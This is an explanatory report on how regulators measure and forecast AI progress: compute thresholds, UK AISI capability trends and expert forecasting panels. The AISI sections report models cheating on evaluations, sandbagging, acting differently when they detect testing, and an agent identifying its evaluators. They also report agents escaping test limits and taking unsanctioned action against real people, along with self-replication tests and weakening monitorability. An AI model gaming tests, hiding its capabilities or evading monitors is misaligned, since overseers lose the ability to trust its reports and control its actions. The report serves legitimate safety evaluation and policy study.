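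### What a compute count misses

Better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, an eighth of the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues cite V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, as recent examples of this efficiency. No DeepSeek model is on Epoch AI's list, so as far as outsiders can tell, the EU would have to designate these models individually to apply the stricter duties to them.

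Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, also weakens the link between training compute and capability, because the smaller model gains abilities that came from the larger model's compute. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 partly address this by including the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled model counts as general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This is much harder to apply when a company does not disclose that it trained its model on a competitor's outputs. New York's original law explicitly covered distilled models, according to the National Law Review, but the 2026 version does not mention them.

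Experts also disagree about whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Erben and colleagues would exclude it if the developer could reuse the data for other models. They admit that this is hard to reconcile with Recital 111 of the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts toward the threshold.

A model can also do extra computation each time someone uses it. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length before answering, which can greatly improve the answer. None of the three laws counts this computation, because it happens after training. For the same reason, Epoch AI could not estimate the training compute of o1 or its successor o3 from their scores.

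Further training after the main run counts toward the thresholds, but DeepSeek used only about 20% of R1's compute on this stage, and the gain in reasoning was disproportionately large. Erben and colleagues warn that if developers kept reusing old base models and improving them with little compute, compute thresholds would stop working altogether. They saw no sign of this in 2025.

A compute threshold may encourage developers to use methods whose compute is not fully counted. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one. A regulator could count all ten, for a total of 10^26 FLOP, or only the largest, for 10^25. Erben and colleagues prefer counting only the largest because it is simpler, but concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

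### The value of early notice

The best defence of compute thresholds is that they give a regulator notice before a model exists. Erben and colleagues think a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the main training run begins that a model will cross the threshold. As that run usually takes months, the AI Office could hear about a model well before anyone could test it, and use the time to prepare evaluations and find people to run them. The first notification would contain little about risk, so they suggest a second when training ends and a third when the model is final.

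Early notice also helps with models that companies keep for internal use. California's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started training a frontier model, whether or not they plan to release it.

Compute thresholds depend on developers reporting honestly. The AI Office could compare a model's declared compute with its test scores and investigate any model that did surprisingly well, although an efficient model would look the same as an under-reported one. Cloud companies could provide an independent check because they can see roughly how much computation their customers use, but Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand that data. An undeclared training run on a developer's own hardware would be even harder to find.

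## The UK AI Security Institute's measured capability trends

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023 and uses the results to estimate how fast they are improving. Its best-known estimate tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months. The next two leading models it reported on were well ahead of both trends and did so well that AISI's tests could barely measure their abilities.

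### Testing by agreement

AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It does not serve an AI regulator, because the UK has none. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many British regulators deal with some harms from AI but nobody co-ordinates them.

AISI tests models before and after release, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, and companies use its findings to strengthen their safeguards. Companies give AISI access voluntarily. It has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, a partnership with Microsoft and voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its testers normally send tasks to a model that stays on the company's computers. They often cannot train the model further, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends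 Report*, so they may miss abilities that extra training would bring out.

Members of Parliament have begun to question this arrangement. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the minister for AI whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test. Two months later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the "lack of statutory powers for model access" among ten gaps in British policy. The list also included the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop dangerous development.

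The government's response so far contains no plan to compel access. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The only bill in the announcement, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would tighten security rules for essential services and data centres but, as described there, does not deal with access to AI models. Companies can therefore refuse AISI access, although it tests far more models than the EU panel does. They cannot lawfully refuse the European Commission when it uses its power to evaluate a model.

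### How tests become a trend

AISI took its method from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The method starts with a set of tasks and the time each would take a human expert. In AISI's main set of cyber tasks, its "narrow suite", a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. According to AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed experts on over a third of these tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

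Each model then attempts the tasks. Models generally succeed less often as tasks get longer, so the testers fit an S-shaped curve to the results. A simple version is

P(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/h₅₀)^β)

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time T. The model succeeds half the time on tasks of length h₅₀, and β controls how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through a chosen success rate. For a rate of 80%, rearranging the formula gives

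h₈₀ = h₅₀ × (1/4)^(1/β)

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a horizon means little without its success rate. AISI's 80% horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. This is how long the tasks would take an expert, and the model may need more or less time.

The last step is to plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve:

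h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/D)

Here h₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then and D is the doubling time. Over twelve months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, if it doubles every 8 months, and by a factor of about 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months.

The gap between the forecasts widens with time. If models can now do one-hour tasks, a doubling time of 8 months means they will manage tasks that take a 40-hour working week in about three and a half years, while a doubling time of 4.7 months means just over two years. Both estimates assume that the trend will continue, and AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

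### The position in December 2025

AISI published its first overall assessment, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. It drew on tests of more than 30 models.

| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on software tasks that take an expert an hour or more | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
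| Length of cyber task completed half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour (mid-2025) |
| Score on biology questions, against experts with PhDs | About 40% lower (2022) | About 60% higher (2025) |
| Success on simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Expert time needed to get around one model's safeguards on biology | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours (a model released six months later) |

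Some of these results are less dramatic than they sound. The experts scored only 38% on the biology questions, which AISI made deliberately hard. The best model's score was 60% higher, or about 61%, so it still got many of them wrong. The self-replication tests used simplified versions of the tasks a model would need to complete to copy itself to other computers. Models did best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and keep running. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

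In a study closer to practical use, non-experts used frontier models to write instructions for a laboratory procedure with viruses. Their odds of producing a feasible set were 4.7 times those of people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also had laboratories test some of the model-written instructions to check that its scoring was accurate. These results are stronger evidence than a quiz score, though workable instructions are only one part of an experiment.

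The last row of the table shows progress by developers, but it compares only two models on one of the best-defended subjects. AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. Protection depended mainly on how much effort the company had put in, and more capable models weren't reliably better protected.

AISI did not name the models or companies in its results. This may help it keep the companies' co-operation, but a regulator reading the report could learn only how fast the field was moving, not which company to investigate. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, states that the report was not meant to make policy recommendations. AISI intends to publish regular editions, but it could drop this plan more easily than a legal duty to report.

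### The cyber estimate speeds up

The report gave eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time for cyber tasks. In February 2026, AISI estimated the doubling time at 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared.

AISI calls this an acceleration, and it probably is one, but some of the difference between 8 and 4.7 months could come from changes in the period covered and in how AISI measured task length. The chart in the December report began in early 2023, so the newer estimate gives much more weight to the reasoning models. The December chart also relied on experts' estimates of how long tasks would take, while the later work used both estimates and timed attempts.

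Two checks support the faster figure. When AISI left out any one model, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also applied the same analysis to METR's results on software tasks and got 4.2 months. This agreement is informative because METR uses different tasks, but the two organisations use the same method and test many of the same models.

AISI later tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only six tasks in its suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth after AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process.

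The two models' time horizons were very uncertain because AISI had too few tasks that they sometimes failed. Testers need these to find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%. Without enough of them, testers can tell that the horizon is long but not how long. In May AISI could not yet say whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. That version was also the first model to complete the second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's December report had said that frontier models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks, but this was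 out of date within about five months.

AISI's earlier results for Mythos Preview came from a version it tested before release. A newer version with the same name did better, and a regulator that required only one test per model release would have missed the improvement.

These ranges are still easier than a real target because they are small networks with no active defenders, and the attacker starts with access. AISI is building harder ranges with defences.

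### How much the testing budget matters

For its February estimate, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task. The limit kept results comparable over time, and without it the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. However, someone trying to break into a network can use more tokens than that.

AISI measured the effect of token limits in *More compute, more capability*, published in the summer of 2026. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. A low limit affects the longest tasks most, because the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a person would need. A task that takes a person an hour requires millions of tokens, and a week's work requires billions. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

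A larger token budget also made the trend steeper, because newer models make better use of it than older ones. At 50 million tokens, the line for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper. Shortening the estimated doubling time of 4.7 months by the corresponding factor of 1.6 would give about 2.9 months, or roughly 17-fold growth in a year. This is only a rough illustration of the budget's effect, because AISI has not published such a figure and fitted the steeper line to a different set of models. AISI's blog lists no newer doubling time up to late October.

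The new 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in AISI's suite in May, so it is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks. The new 2-hour horizon seems surprisingly low, because Mythos Preview had a perfect score on tasks of eight hours or more with the same limit. The model may have failed a fair number of shorter tasks, or the figure may describe the fitted trend rather than the best model.

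A regulator that wants a single number would have to choose a budget first. A low budget suits comparisons between models, while a high one better indicates what a well-funded attacker could do and what others will be able to do as models become cheaper to use.

### Other weaknesses in the estimates

The doubling time is estimated from only a few models and a few long tasks. Expert times are also uncertain, because some experts may be much faster than others and AISI has timed few people on the six longest tasks. Adding more long tasks could raise or lower the horizons, depending on how hard they are.

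The cyber suite covers only some of the skills an attacker needs, and its results may be a poor guide to performance in other subjects. Even within a subject, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. More computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget.

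Several of AISI's choices make models look weaker than they are. It doesn't always build the best available scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Two weeks of work on a scaffold raised one model's cyber score by nearly 10 percentage points. Progress may also look slower than it was, because AISI tested later versions of some models released before 2025 but plotted the results at the models' original release dates. This made the early models look better than they had been at launch.

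Cheating, by contrast, probably makes models look more capable than they are. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that gets the answer through a flaw in the test may score points without having the skill the test was meant to measure. To catch this, evaluators have to read many records of what the model did.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models could sandbag when told to. It then used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for unprompted sandbagging, and found no models that reasoned openly about underperforming. In a few cases, though, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. AISI accepts that sandbagging could have happened in ways its monitor couldn't detect.

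Hiding the test from the model is difficult. In another experiment, AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment and tried to keep it from finding out where it was. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. This information would have been enough for an agent to behave differently for AISI, though the experiment does not show that agents do so.

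### Models are getting harder to monitor

AISI also tracks how easily people can oversee models in use. Developers often have one AI model monitor another's actions, written reasoning or both. A model is "monitorable" to the extent that such a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable.

In May 2026 AISI published a report on how this kind of oversight could erode. AISI then measured the relevant properties when it tested new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 December, reports that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

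This is one of the few cases in which an expert body warned about AI and then checked its warning against measurements within months. AISI predicted the direction correctly but underestimated the pace in places. Because AISI produced both the warning and the measurements, outside researchers would need to repeat the measurements to confirm them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also describes what others have reported.

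The finding affects AISI's own methods, because its search for sandbagging relied on what models wrote in their reasoning. Such a search is less reassuring if the reasoning reveals less. A company's promise to monitor its models may also give a regulator less assurance next year than it does today, even if the company's monitoring stays the same.

AISI could simply publish this finding, which would not fit easily into one of the EU panel's qualified alerts.

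### How quickly the results reached government

AISI can work quickly when a company gives it early access to a model. It tested Mythos Preview before release and had published its cyber results on its blog by 20 April 2026.

AISI took longer to update the public on the trend. It estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months in February but published the estimate in May. Anyone outside government who relied on AISI's published figure in the meantime would have used eight months. The three-month delay was more than half the new doubling time. Officials may have known sooner, since AISI says it tracks progress in cyber abilities to help governments prepare, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defence.

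AISI's estimates also help the government judge how long it has to prepare before an ability spreads. In July 2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Users can cheaply remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the model. If the gap holds, defenders have roughly half a year after a new closed model is released before a similar ability is available without effective safeguards.

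AISI cannot do this monitoring without interruption. It stopped its riskiest cyber tests in August, after agents in one of them took unsanctioned action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute was ready to resume most testing by 1 October. The UK government therefore had less information than usual about the most dangerous cyber abilities for over a month.

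The institute's most visible influence on policy came from its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November. Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). AISI believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It also said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

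Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international agreement during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. He wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks, and suggested that these experts might work inside the companies. The government also cited £500 million in the latest Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. In early December the NCSC published a warning to all organisations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

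It is hard to tell how much of this came from AISI's measurements. Burnham credited the institute, but also his conversations with AI companies and other leaders. A recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, in which the government suspected the attackers had used AI, gave him another reason to act. The passages he read out were about AI building AI and losing control of it, and did not mention time horizons.

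The letter reached the Prime Minister and the public within about a day, far faster than the EU's alert procedure normally allows. Burnham chose to publish it, but no law required him to reply, and if he had ignored it, the public might never have heard of it.

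## Expert surveys and forecasting panels on AI progress

Tests such as AISI's measure models that already exist. To learn about the models of 2028 or 2030, a regulator has to extend a trend or ask people what they expect. Researchers have asked AI experts and skilled forecasters such questions for years, and enough of the outcomes are now known to check the forecasts. Most respondents expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and their forecasts were sometimes more than a decade too late. One group predicted test scores well a year ahead, but even they underestimated progress in cyber and biology, the areas regulators worry about most.

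### How expert elicitation works

Expert elicitation depends on precise questions, which name an event, a deadline and the evidence that will settle the answer. One example is whether an AI system will reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. A vague question, such as "Will AI soon be good at mathematics?", produces answers that nobody can score. Experts answer with a probability. If the question is about a quantity, such as a test score, they usually give a middle estimate and a range.

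In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts first answer questions alone and anonymously. The organisers then show them how the group answered and why, and the experts can revise their answers, often over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds and harder for the most eminent person to sway the rest. In some forecasting tournaments, participants argue with one another directly and can win money for accurate forecasts.

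Organisers pool the experts' answers, often by taking the median. If three experts answer 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 10% and the mean is 25%. Using the median keeps a single careless answer from distorting the result, but it can also hide a well-founded warning.

Once the outcome is known, researchers can score each forecast. The usual measure is the Brier score,

B = (p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, domain experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6% in 2022. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, had given it 2.3%. Their scores on this question are

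experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955

Someone who had said 50% would have scored 0.25. One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 2.3% chance happen about one time in 43, so researchers average over many questions. Forecasters also get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q, their expected score for answering p is q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

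The format of a question can greatly change people's answers. In a survey of the public, people who gave the risk of human extinction as odds ("1 in X") put it about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. When readers raised this result in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an institute employee replied that the effect was probably weaker among experts, but the researchers had not tested this.

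### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad forecasts come from a tournament that the institute ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had been settled by the time the institute published its check on their accuracy.

Three of the AI questions were about scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Models did much better than most participants expected. Across these tests and the Olympiad, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

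Although cautious about some technologies, the participants greatly overestimated green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Experts forecast that these machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

Individual members of both groups failed to beat two very simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. Many of the questions suited simple rules because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Even so, a regulator should compare any panel's forecast with a plain trend line before giving it much weight.

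The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's estimates, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so the short-term results do not settle the dispute.

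Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback comes slowly. One partial remedy is to reward people for predicting what other participants will say, which the organisers can check immediately. However, this tests how well someone understands the group's views, which may be wrong.

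### A standing panel and its early misses

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to survey every month until 2028. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Participants explain their forecasts in writing, and the institute repeats some questions to see how views change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, describes a way to pool the panellists' full ranges that preserves disagreement a median would hide.

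Most of the questions concern 2030 or later, but models have already overtaken several forecasts.

In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so a few lucky solutions could change the score a lot. Even so, the forecast was far off, because a model reached the score expected for 2030 within weeks.

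The spring 2026 survey asked about METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks, which was 1.5 hours on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

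Extrapolating the existing trend would have been more accurate than this forecast. The forecast rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. In February, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data. At that rate, the time horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to about six hours by the end of December.

Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, also predicted six hours. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion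 by July. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so the comparison supports a view Todd already held, but the outcomes are easy to check.

Todd's own earlier forecasts were also often too low, and Todd now sees two main reasons. Progress sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between the old and new trends. Todd also underrated small gains in test scores. On a typical growth curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

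Experts' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with AI in September 2026, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported.

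The 60% forecast has a good Brier score of 0.16, even though the event came more than 13 years before the deadline. Todd, who had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, has a poor score of 0.86. A question with one distant deadline can therefore make a panel look more accurate than it was. The organisers should ask about several dates to help a regulator decide when to act.

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right.

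### How wording changed the results

In one LEAP question, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and predicted what share of the panel would choose each as the best fit in 2030. On average, they predicted 23% for rapid progress. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but a predicted share of the panel is not the probability of an outcome. For example, someone who predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

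The institute corrected its report after readers objected. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal also argues that many panellists probably misread the question because it was so long and complicated. If so, rewording the report does not fix their answers. Separately, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the institute's summary of the survey published in February 2026. It argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the summary made superforecasters sound keener on AI forecasting than the full report did.

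Whether an event fulfils a forecast can depend on the exact wording of the question. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

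The same survey includes forecasts that a regulator could use more directly. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For a catastrophe by 2100 that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, the estimate was 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These forecasts have no track record, but they show that the experts think the risk depends heavily on the speed of progress.

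### Where forecasters came closer

Some forecasters came closer. At the end of 2024, 421 people accepted an invitation from the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, to forecast what AI would do in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
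| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Professional cyber competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The two most accurate forecasts were almost exact. But the largest error on a capability test was for cyber skills, and respondents made a similar error on weapons. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during the year, and it did. Many had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons, and some thought companies would avoid reporting alarming results.

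These forecasters were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this later were just as accurate, so the early dates don't seem to explain why the group did well. The one-year horizon probably helped more, as did having recent scores to extrapolate from for most of the tests.

### Scenarios written for governments

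Governments have also used scenarios, which describe several possible futures without giving a probability for each. The UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030 before the AI summit of November 2023. They varied in how capable and safe AI became, who controlled it, how widely people used it and how well countries co-operated. They included one in which powerful systems behaved unpredictably and another in which users and investors were disappointed by AI. The OECD later set out four scenarios to 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

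Officials can use scenarios to test whether a rule would still work on each path AI progress might take. The EU's compute threshold, for example, would remain useful for much longer if progress stalled than if it accelerated. But scenarios cannot be given a Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability forecasts, and they give officials no reason to prepare for one path before another. A minister who dislikes the alarming scenarios can plan only for the others.

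### The revisions of late 2026

Several well-known forecasters moved their forecast dates much earlier in November 2026. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. Todd notes that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of its time.

The group's own dates have moved back and forth. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough at writing software that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made only slight changes to their dates and felt somewhat more confident (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines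 Update*, 2026).

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself probably accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

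Lifland and colleagues reached these dates with several methods, most of which pointed to some time between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the methods share inputs, including METR's estimate and AI companies' reports about their own work. METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible errors and could not firmly explain why their August model had failed. They also want a pause in frontier development, which could bias their forecasts, although they say openly how wrong their model was.

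Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes, moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in November. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other revisions and the views of many sceptics. Several people revised their views in response to the same METR report, so a regulator should not count each revision as separate evidence.

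LEAP's forecasts are much later than these. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that "artificial general intelligence" exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. The definition requires AI to beat nearly all professionals at almost all desk work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The cost limit may explain a few years of the gap but hardly two decades, since the AI Futures Project's milestone requires even greater ability. The LEAP experts answered six months before METR's report, and their next answers to the same question will show how much it changed their views.

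### AI systems as forecasters

Regulators may soon be able to get forecasts without a human panel. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In spring 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points per question. In summer 2026, they led by 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The four best individual forecasters were still human.

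The Forecasting Research Institute's own test supports the same conclusion. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on the test and the best AI model had 0.101 (lower is better). In July 2026 the institute announced that AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but had argued a year earlier that AI could not compete.

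AI forecasting appeals to regulators mainly because it is cheaper and faster than using human forecasters. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks for each problem. An AI system could update hundreds of forecasts every day. But regulators most need answers to conditional questions, such as how a rule would change the chance of an accident, and Alexander notes that researchers still need to find out how well AI answers these. A regulator might also end up using a model made by a company it supervises to make forecasts about that company's products.

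### What a regulator can take from the forecasts

Most past errors in forecasting AI capabilities were dates set too late, but bringing every date forward by a fixed amount would be a crude correction. The errors ranged from almost nothing on some one-year questions to nearly three decades on mathematics, and forecasters who have learned from them may already have corrected their estimates. Todd's forecasts improved after late 2025 for this reason. It would be safer to treat a panel's median as a cautious estimate and also prepare for the dates given by its most optimistic quarter.

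Pooling is worth doing but has a strict limit. If a panel uses the mean of its members' forecasts, then

pooled Brier score = average individual score − spread of the forecasts

where the spread is the average squared distance from the mean. If the event happens, the three experts who said 5%, 10% and 60% have an average score of 0.62 and a spread of 0.06, so their pooled score is 0.56. Pooling can never do worse than the average member, but it cannot remove an error that everyone shares, as most forecasters did on mathematics. Adding people helps only if they know something. On Metaculus, a team of all 274 AI systems did far worse than the ten best.

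Pooled forecasts are generally reliable on other subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions, in which events happened about as often as the forecasts implied. But the forecasts were systematically biased in some of the areas with the highest stakes.

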